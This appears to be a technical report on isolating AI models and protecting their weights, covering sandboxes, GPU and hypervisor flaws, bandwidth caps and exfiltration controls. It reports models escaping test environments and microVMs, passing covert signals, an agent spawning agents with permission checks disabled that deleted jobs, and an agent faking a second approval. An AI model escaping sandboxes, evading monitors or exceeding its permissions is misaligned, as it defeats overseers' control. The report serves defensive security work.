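| Separate computer | The network, if there is one, and the administrators | A whole machine, and slow transfers | Full | Hacking tests of the strongest models |

A restricted process is an ordinary program that runs under extra rules. For example, NVIDIA offers a sandbox for AI agents that limits which files the agent can open and which system calls it can make, runs it under an account with few permissions, and blocks network connections by default. NVIDIA points out that all of these rules still apply when the agent has a GPU. However, GPU access also lets the agent send requests to the GPU driver, which it could not do before.

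A container gives a program its own view of the file system and of the other running programs. The program's system calls still go to the same kernel that the rest of the machine uses, so one serious kernel flaw can let the program escape the container.

gVisor, an open source project that Google started, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that answers most of the sandboxed code's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real one. An attacker normally has to break gVisor first and then find another flaw in the little that remains reachable. Programs that constantly open files or network connections run more slowly under gVisor, while those that mostly do arithmetic hardly notice.

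A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, presents each one with what looks like a separate computer. Firecracker and Kata Containers use small virtual machines, often called microVMs, that leave out most of the devices a normal computer has.

The remaining option is a fully separate computer. Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) thought that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking abilities, which may need a fully cordoned-off test environment. Such a machine sits idle between tests, and somebody has to move models in and results out without reconnecting it to other systems.

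### Why a GPU weakens a container

To use a GPU, a program in a container sends requests to NVIDIA's driver. Part of that driver runs inside the host's kernel with full permissions, so a flaw in it can give the program control of the host. The container doesn't prevent this, because the operator has to let programs inside it reach the driver for the GPU to work.

gVisor doesn't solve the problem, because it has no replacement for the driver. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for this feature, proposes passing GPU requests on to the host's real driver, and lists extra isolation between GPU programs as something the project is not trying to provide. According to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, which documents Google's hosted version, gVisor with a GPU still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel but not against all flaws in NVIDIA's driver. Google's own AI chips involve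 a similar compromise. gVisor's *TPU Support* reports a negligible slowdown on them but less isolation from the host's hardware than ordinary programs get.

Google also warns customers not to let sandboxed programs take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them from each other. The Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA's workstation cards showed how badly one program can harm another on the same GPU.

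Compatibility also limits where gVisor can be used. When gVisor (2023) first ran the image generator Stable Diffusion on a sandboxed GPU, its developers had tested only some PyTorch programs, on four NVIDIA GPU models and with particular driver versions. Google now supports only the latest and the default driver for each release of its service, so an operator who needs an urgent driver fix may have to wait until gVisor supports that version. According to Google Cloud, some GPU features don't work in the sandbox, including RDMA, which lets machines read each other's memory directly over the network. Large training runs depend on RDMA, so gVisor is a poor fit for the training program itself.

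A virtual machine can avoid sharing the driver through passthrough, in which the hypervisor gives it a whole GPU and it runs its own copy of the driver. A driver flaw then gives an attacker control of the virtual machine but not of the host. Northflank, which sells sandboxes, explains that this requires an IOMMU to restrict the GPU's memory access and a hypervisor that supports passthrough. Firecracker and Google's microVMs don't support it, but Kata Containers does, and NVIDIA documents tools for assigning its GPUs to Kata machines. However, each sandbox ties up a whole GPU, even if it uses only a tenth of it.

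In most cases a developer can avoid all of this by keeping untrusted code away from GPUs. A model that runs commands produces them as text, so a GPU server can generate the text and send it to a sandbox on another machine, which executes the command and returns the output. The weights are then never on the same host as the untrusted code. This doesn't work for outside models or for a model that is learning to write GPU programs, and those are the cases that justify passthrough or a separate computer.

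### Flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

Most GPU containers depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects each container to the host's GPUs when the container starts. The toolkit needs elevated permissions on the host to do this, so a flaw in it, like a flaw in the driver, can let code escape the container.

In September 2024 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in its Container Toolkit that could give a specially made container image access to the host's files. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe the fixed version, 1.16.2, as a critical security update for all users. Many users install the toolkit through the larger GPU Operator package, and NVIDIA told them to update that package to version 24.6.2.

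The second major flaw, CVE-2025-23266, became public in July 2025, and the security company Wiz named it NVIDIAScape. It affected some of the hooks, small programs that the toolkit runs while it prepares a container, and let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.0 and lists data tampering and disclosure as possible results. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) reported that it could severely threaten managed AI cloud services, where customers' containers run on the provider's machines. On 18 July, a day after publication, CISA had seen no exploitation but rated the technical impact as total, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025).

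Both flaws matter most to companies that run other people's containers. A developer that builds every image itself is exposed mainly if an attacker gets a malicious image into its supply chain, as happened to users of LiteLLM's Docker images in October 2026. An inventory search for vulnerable copies of the toolkit has to cover the host machines, because the toolkit is installed there and not in the containers.

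### A virtual machine that could read its host's memory

Many cloud providers use KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to isolate customers' virtual machines from each other. In November 2026 the security company Terra Security published CVE-2026-99312, a flaw in KVM. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers rented a virtual machine from the provider DigitalOcean and used the flaw to read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory. On a shared server, the host's memory can include the memory of other customers' machines.

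At 2 bytes per parameter, 127 gigabytes can hold a model of about 63 billion parameters, but only 8% of Kimi K3's files. A model that is answering users keeps most of its weights in GPU memory, so the host's memory is more likely to contain passwords, keys and checkpoints being written to disk. The researchers also showed on their own server that a virtual machine could change the host kernel's memory, so the flaw allowed tampering as well as theft.

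The flaw affected only hosts that had AMD processors and allowed nested virtualization, in which a virtual machine runs others inside itself. The attacker also needed full control of a virtual machine on that host. Many of the providers the researchers surveyed had left nested virtualization off on AMD and were not affected. Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw, but there is no guidance on how to detect a past one.

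The fix is to update the host's kernel or turn nested virtualization off. But a company that rents virtual machines generally needs nested virtualization to run microVMs inside them, and Northflank falls back to gVisor where it isn't available. So the setting that allows a stronger sandbox for the customer's code also exposed the provider's host to this flaw.

Red Hat gave the flaw a preliminary rating of 5.6 because it believed the flaw could only interrupt service, while the Linux kernel team scored it 8.8. The test at DigitalOcean supports the higher score. The flaw came from a 2022 patch for another security problem in nested virtualization, and it stayed in the kernel for almost four years.

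### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software and entered Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) reports that it deactivated and encrypted this model and restricted researchers' access to it. This protects weights more directly than any other change the company has announced. A deactivated model needs no decrypted copy in memory, so a thief would have to obtain the key as well as the file. The strength of this protection depends on who holds the key and whether other copies exist.

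OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider changes as they stood in August:

- OpenAI requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and for software that an attack could compromise while it processes a model's output. A program that only reads the output is easy to overlook.
- It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent permissions.
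- It designed its network controls so that one compromised program or service could not open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.
- It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

These measures delayed OpenAI's work and required substantial computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In mid-August a significant number of projects were still on hold because OpenAI had not finished moving them to the new controls.

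The new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days. (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, dates this to 2 September, but the 11-day pause ended on 1 October, which fits 20 September.) OpenAI was still introducing the controls in August, so the model may have been on a system that did not yet have them. The monitors detected the escape, which is a good reason to fund them.

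OpenAI then cut live internet access from all frontier model training. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, the models now search a stored copy of the web. The isolation is still incomplete, because tests need some outside connections to run and to be monitored. Anthropic had cut live internet access from its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

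To test the new environment, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models try to break out, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some of the models escaped from microVMs that OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes as hardened, and some passed signals between supposedly separate machines. OpenAI sent fixes to Kata Containers, gVisor, Moby (the project behind Docker) and the Linux kernel. Together, these projects cover every kind of sandbox in the table except the separate computer. A company that uses any of them should install the fixes and, like OpenAI, assume that more flaws remain.

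OpenAI concluded that its models had found no easy way to escape undetected by its monitors. This is the company's own assessment, and outsiders have also found problems. KSL reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems the day before. California, which sued OpenAI in November, says there were at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped test environments, though no court has yet examined that figure.

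EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job, and that the output also stops if the control system fails. In August the target had been to raise an alert within 30 minutes and give staff another 30 to rule out a false alarm. The difference matters for theft because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry a 2-terabyte model in under half an hour, but only about 44 gigabytes in 35 seconds. However, the 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the instruction, and stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop a copying program it has already started.

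### How one shared component defeats three barriers

Companies usually respond to flaws like these by adding layers. Suppose that an attacker has to get through three barriers, that each fails 10% of the time, and that the failures are independent. These rates are invented. The chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that the barriers have one component in common, such as an administrator's account that can turn any of them off, and that the attacker has a 5% chance of taking it over. The attacker succeeds either through that component or, in the other 95% of cases, by defeating the barriers one at a time:

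0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

The shared component makes a breach about 50 times as likely. Adding a fourth barrier that depends on the same component would barely help, since the chance of a breach would still be just over 5%. Halving the chance of losing the shared component would reduce it to about 2.6%. Two barriers with nothing in common would reduce it further, to 1%. A long list of defences is therefore weak evidence of security unless somebody has checked what they depend on.

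Barriers should share no software, credentials or administrators. OpenAI similarly calls for security controls that are robust and independent of one another in its technical report on the July incident.

To apply the rule, a reviewer can take each pair of barriers and look for a single flaw, stolen password or person that would disable both. Two containers on the same host fail this test because they share a kernel. A sandbox and a firewall fail it if the same login controls both, even if their software is different. They also fail if one engineer configures both, because that engineer could make the same mistake in each or be bribed to disable both. The cluster's scheduling software deserves particular attention because it often decides which sandbox each job gets, and anyone who controls it may be able to start a job without one.

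One reasonable way to run code written by a model is in gVisor, inside a virtual machine on a host that holds no weights. A different team, with separate logins, manages the firewall around that host, and the logs go to a system that neither team can alter. Each layer then protects against flaws in another. For example, exploiting the KVM flaw required full control of the virtual machine, so code running in gVisor would first have had to escape gVisor. Limits on outgoing traffic and confidential computing can add further barriers, provided they also protect against flaws in the other layers.

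No company can follow the rule completely. Almost every option in the table runs on Linux, and machines from the same supplier share the same processor flaws. A team that used different software for every layer would also have more products to patch and more settings to get wrong.

Separate components don't guarantee independent failures either, because an attacker who is good enough to defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the next. Suppose that one attacker in ten is an expert who gets past each barrier 91% of the time, and that the other nine succeed 1% of the time. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time on average:

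0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1

But the chance that all three fail is now

0.1 × 0.91³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ = 0.075, or about 7.5%

That is worse than the shared-component case, even though these barriers share nothing. Almost all of the risk comes from the experts, and AI models that can write exploits may give more attackers expert-level ability. Against experts, a company gains more from one barrier they can't defeat with software, such as keeping the weights on machines with no connection to the sandbox, than from another layer like the ones they have already beaten.

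## Limiting who and what can move weights out

A developer that can't find every flaw in its software can still make it hard to move the weights off the systems that hold them. Limits on moving the weights also apply to people who are allowed to handle the files, and both well-known leaks of model weights came from such people.

### How weights and secrets have leaked

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required a software flaw, because the developers had already sent the files to outsiders.

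No newer leak of a leading model's weights seems to have become public. The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerns documents rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The pages described the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models.

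In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Ding was sentenced to one year minus one day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities over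 the theft, including a company Ding had founded (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 exposed other valuable assets. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* describes the first, an unsecured data cache that researchers found in March. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about a 186-page company document, describes the second, which happened in April.

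| Case | What got out | How | Did a software flaw play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Somebody shared files that Meta had sent to approved researchers | No |
| miqu, 2024 | Compressed weights | A customer's employee shared them | No |
| Ding, 2022 to 2023 | Over 2,000 pages of trade secrets | An employee uploaded them | No |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Access to nearly 3,000 unpublished files | A data cache was open to the public | A configuration error |
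| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of restricted models for about two weeks, but no weights | Contractors at outside vendors obtained an API key | Yes, in a data collection platform |

In this table, permitted access looks like a bigger danger than software flaws, but the sample is skewed. The public learned of the two weight leaks because somebody posted the files. A state that stole weights through a software flaw would keep the theft secret, and the developer might never notice it.

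### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six Chinese AI companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

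Distillation produces a different model with some of the original's abilities. It needs no intrusion into the developer's servers, so none of the controls below would stop it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the copier's model. If each transcript were 40 kilobytes, 10,000 of them would total only 400 megabytes. To defend against distillation, the company shows users a summary of a model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text that Anthropic's newest public model writes between actions. It describes these defences as "not yet highly robust".

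Anthropic also expects that closing off distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive.

### Fewer people and programs with access

Most researchers need a model's answers, not its files, so a developer can give them an interface and keep the weights elsewhere. RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and authorising fewer people to access them.

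Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes more than 100 controls, including one that lets employees' computers run only approved programs. ASL-3 is the company's standard for resisting sophisticated non-state attackers. By August 2026, Anthropic also listed hardware security keys, approval of individual devices and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts.

AI agents need similar limits. ai.rud.is describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led it to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover the employee's AI use or these agents, so staff noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. Copying a file would have left no such clue. Anthropic has since added controls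 that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

### Approval by two people

With two-party approval, nobody can copy weights or change who has access to them without a second person's consent. A developer can enforce this through its login system, but an intruder who takes over that system can change the rule. Splitting the decryption key between two people is stronger. Suppose that the key is 1011. The developer generates a random number of the same length, such as 0110, and gives it to the first person. The second person's share has a 1 wherever the key and the first share differ:

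1011 compared with 0110 gives 1101

Comparing the two shares in the same way gives 1011 again. Either share alone reveals nothing, because it fits every possible key equally well. A real key might have 256 digits instead of four. The machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, so it needs protection too.

Approval from a second account doesn't always come from a second person. The attacker behind the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 submitted and approved it with stolen tokens. According to ai.rud.is, an AI agent in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute proposed a malicious change to an open source project and used a second account to fake approval. Each approver therefore needs a separate device and a hardware key.

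A two-party approval rule must also allow routine work. A server that restarts at night must load the weights without waiting for two people to approve it, so automatic loading usually depends on trust in the loading program. Two-party approval would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta intended to send the files to the people it had approved.

### Encryption at rest

Encrypting the stored files (encryption at rest) means that someone who takes a disk, a backup or a file from a badly configured storage account also needs the key. It works best for models that nobody is running, such as the prototype that OpenAI encrypted after the July incident. Programs that train or serve a model have to decrypt it, so the list of accounts and programs that can use the key matters more than the permissions on the files, and a reviewer should ask for that list.

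### Confidential computing and its physical attacks

Confidential computing extends this protection to a model in use. The details vary by product, but the main steps are similar:

1. The processor starts the serving program in a protected area of memory that the host's own software can't read.
2. It calculates a hash of that program and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware. This signed statement is called an attestation.
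3. A separate key server checks the signature and the hash. It sends the decryption key only if both are correct.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

Confidential computing matters most to developers who rent their computers, because with it a cloud provider's administrators can't simply read the weights from the host's memory. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than its cloud provider. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and the post points out that these could include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

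However, some of the provider's staff also have physical access to the machines. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that used a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM's device cost about $50 and worked with DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail's cost less than $1,000 and worked with the newer DDR5. TEE.fail recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys for signing attestations. With a signing key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the key server would then send that machine the key to the weights. TEE.fail showed that forging attestations this way also undermines confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs.

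*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardware makers generally don't promise to prevent physical attacks. It adds that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the main processor's protected area to isolate GPU memory and verify code, so a compromised processor can expose the GPU too. Current products also can't stop a compromised host from combining approved operations in a way that leaks data. Confidential computing is still worth using against remote intruders and curious administrators, but the developer also needs to control who can open the servers.

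### A cap on outgoing traffic

Weights are far larger than most things a thief might want, so a developer can slow their removal by limiting how much data leaves the system. For a 2-terabyte model:

2 terabytes × 8 = 16 trillion bits

At 1 gigabit per second: 16 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

At 1 megabit per second: 16 trillion ÷ 1 million = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

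The developer may also keep a copy compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 4. That copy takes up only 0.5 terabytes, and a thief would choose it if it worked almost as well as the original.

| Cap | Time to remove 2 terabytes | Time to remove 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
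| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The cap has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out of the system. If a hundred servers could each send 1 megabit per second, they could move 2 terabytes out in less than two days. Someone also has to notice the theft before it finishes. At 1 megabit per second, an unnoticed intruder could remove 324 gigabytes in 30 days, which is 16% of the larger file but 65% of the smaller one.

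A bandwidth cap does almost nothing to protect smaller secrets. If Ding's 2,000 pages took up 100 megabytes, they would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Passwords and most source code would also get through quickly.

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* offers some evidence for a related control, blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones. It reviews 70 breaches and concludes that this control, together with hardware-backed logins and a ban on unapproved programs, could have prevented or seriously impeded more than 65% of them. The figure covers all three measures together and depends on one person's judgement in hindsight.

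### What Anthropic has published about its limits

Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025, without giving figures. It said its security systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested that somebody was stealing weights. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before being detected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. Introducing the limits also forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

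The traffic limits were among the ten controls for protecting weights that the company listed in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Hiding such details from attackers is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the traffic limits have important exceptions.

Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-day flaws, and it says that no frontier developer currently protects its weights against such attackers. It expects protecting weights to become harder as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

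### When the service itself sends out terabytes

A low cap is easiest to apply to a training cluster, which has little reason to send much data to the outside world. Public services are harder. Suppose that a service produces a trillion tokens a day and that each token takes up 4 bytes:

1 trillion × 4 bytes = 4 terabytes a day

That is an average of about 370 megabits per second. Under a cap that allowed this much traffic, a thief who could use the whole connection could remove a 2-terabyte model in half a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed limit assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs to send, and they write that other controls are necessary where this is not true.

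One way to limit the risk is to send less data out of the protected system. The developer can first remove a model's reasoning from its answers, combine results or extract only the necessary information. It can also move programs that need a lot of data into the protected system. These measures help most with internal research, because paying customers usually want the full answer.

Another approach is to check outgoing data. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reports that by October 2026 it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless error. The project's stated aim is to protect the integrity of outputs, but the same check could expose an intruder who replaced answers with pieces of the weights.

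Even occasional checks might be enough. If an average answer takes up 4,000 bytes, a thief would have to replace 500 million answers to move 2 terabytes:

2 trillion ÷ 4,000 = 500 million

Checking one answer in 100,000 would then catch about 5,000 of the replacements. The check has to run on a machine the intruder doesn't control. It would be less effective against someone who hid data in small variations between plausible answers, but each answer would then carry much less data, so the theft would take longer.

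### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to meet the highest of RAND's five security levels, which means withstanding top-priority operations by the most capable states. Its draft standard of March 2026 assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its named contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though according to the acknowledgements, being listed does not imply endorsement. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

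The design has an outer network with smaller "weight enclaves" inside it:

| Part | What happens there | Code that may run | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, fine-tuning, answering requests and studying the model's internals | Only tested and signed programs | A link to the outer network with a physical limit on outgoing data |
| Outer network | Other research, including experiments that AI models write | Unreviewed code, if it runs in a confined environment | Encrypted links between the developer's own sites |

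Neither part connects to outside networks, which is what the draft means by "air-gapped". Engineers can't write and test code interactively inside an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit on outgoing data, so it should still hold if intruders take over the software or go undetected. Larger transfers have to travel under guard on encrypted disks or other physical media.

The public cannot reach any component of the outer network, so the draft avoids much of the problem of a busy service. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a company whose models are close to automating AI research and are worth more for internal work than for serving customers. A developer wanting to sell access to the same model would need another arrangement.

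The draft also doesn't set a number for the limit, which would depend on the model's size and the threat. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow the draft even if one's limit let a thief take the weights in days and the other's in years.

### The conflict with training at several sites

Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Developers sometimes train one model across several data centres, as Google reported doing for Gemini Ultra in 2023. The sites repeatedly exchange weight updates, and one full set of updates can be as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, one 2-terabyte exchange would take 185 days. A connection fast enough for training could also carry the whole model in minutes or hours.

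Disks can carry that much data. Driving 2 terabytes to another site in two hours gives an average speed of about 2.2 gigabits per second:

16 trillion bits ÷ 7,200 seconds = 2.2 billion bits per second

The main obstacle is the delay. In ordinary training, the sites exchange updates after every step, perhaps every ten seconds. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, reduced communication about 500-fold in experiments on small models. Even with that reduction, ten-second steps would require an exchange about every 83 minutes. The draft suggests exchanging updates once a day on physical media during reinforcement learning, but calls the idea speculative. Each trip would also give couriers a copy of sensitive data, though it would be encrypted.

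Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a long-distance connection can be made safe enough to replace the disks. For ordinary traffic between a developer's sites, the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The task force is unsure whether even several such devices in a row would stop a state attacker. If not, developers may have to build one very large site for each model or find a way to train with far less communication. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether long-distance connections can be made safe, and for new training methods.

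Timing is another difficulty. The task force wants companies to be able to adopt this level of security by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before developers reach that level. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams as early as 2027.

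In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much an air gap would slow its work, though the prototypes lacked matching physical security. It had also begun putting some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

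## Deciding what to patch first

Researchers now publish flaws faster than most companies can install fixes. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, had counted 100,222 published flaws (CVEs) for 2026 by 13 November. Another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of CVEs, so most fixes can wait if a company can tell which ones.

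The 1.4% comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), which divides the number of flaws that VulnCheck first learned attackers were using in the first half of the year (495) by the number of CVEs published in those months. Many of the 495 are years old, so the ratio is not the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw. It was 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen partly because the CVE Program has let more organisations issue identifiers, so more flaws get recorded. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a site that publishes both counts, never divides one by the other.

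Of the 495 flaws, 28 were in AI products, including Ray, LiteLLM, Ollama and MLflow. PyTorch, TensorFlow and vLLM are not on the list. Attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, stole credentials and tried to move further into the network. VulnCheck gives no total for CVEs in AI software, so these figures don't show whether attackers use a larger share of them than of CVEs in other software.

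### Less time to respond

Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found in open source software. In early November it listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The list probably undercounts repairs, since VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 CVEs to Anthropic. By the end of the month the company had confirmed 629 patches for 5,087 flaws, still only about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

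The median time from a CVE's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers used 116 of the 495 flaws on or before the day of publication and another 75 within the following month. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites a study in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fully repair a flaw. A company that took 43 days to repair every flaw would have fixed at least 191 of the 495 after attacks had begun.

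Some attacks come much sooner. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that in November attackers began using five new flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Baines saw the attacks on decoy servers.

Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in attacks mainly to flaws that already had a fix, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. They think attackers may be using AI to compare a program's old and new versions to work out what the fix repaired.

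Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers less time. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and other flaws after 45. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so a long embargo no longer keeps it secret.

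Writing exploits has also become cheap. In October OpenAI had an unreleased model search a common version of Linux for flaws. In 30 hours the model confirmed 1,724 flaws and produced 948 working exploits, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). Each exploit lets an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1,213,430 in API fees, about $1,280 per exploit. OpenAI's system also writes patches, and the company's researchers review the results before reporting them.

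None of the 948 exploits lets an outsider in, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. But code that a model writes during training already runs on such a machine, and an exploit like these could let it escape from a container. Attackers don't have OpenAI's model, but once they have a comparable one, the price would not deter even a small criminal group.

### MONAI Label: an attack before the fix

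Research teams use MONAI Label, an open source server, to label medical scans and train models on them. In September 2026, AI agents working for an attacker found a flaw in the server that its maintainers did not know about. The date comes from two 2026 articles in The Hacker News, *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* and *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day*.

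| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The attacker starts a campaign of about 48 hours against East Asian universities, giving the agents a list of addresses and the goal of taking control. The agents find the flaw on a MONAI Label server and can write files there within about 11 minutes. |
| Later sessions | The agents use the flaw to take full control of that server. The attacker then directs them into a second university's network, which runs the same software. |
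| 19 October | The maintainers add a fix to the public source code. |
| Week of 16 November | Amazon's security team describes the attack. The maintainers publish an advisory, and the flaw receives a CVE number (CVE-2026-133968) and a CVSS score of 9.8. |
| 21 November | Users still have no fixed version to install. The newest release dates from 2024. |
| 23 November | CISA adds the flaw to its known exploited list. |

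CISA listed the flaw 76 days after the campaign began. A company that patches only listed flaws would have had no warning until then, and might have had no patch to install even after the listing. For about four weeks the fix was in the public code but users had no advisory, so anyone who read the change could have learned about the flaw before most users did.

A firewall around the server and a login are ordinary precautions that would have helped throughout. MONAI Label leaves the login off by default. The server also trains models, so an attacker with full control of it can copy or alter any weights stored there.

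Amazon discovered the campaign because the attacker had left the agents' control panel on the internet without a password. More careful attackers may be running similar campaigns unnoticed. Amazon links the campaign to China with moderate confidence, but it has not shown that a government was behind it, nor has it confirmed the break-in at the second university.

### Why training clusters patch slowly

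A large training run lasts weeks or months, and engineers usually pin the version of every library at the start. Updating a library normally requires stopping the run and restarting from a checkpoint, and updating a driver or the kernel often requires rebooting each machine too.

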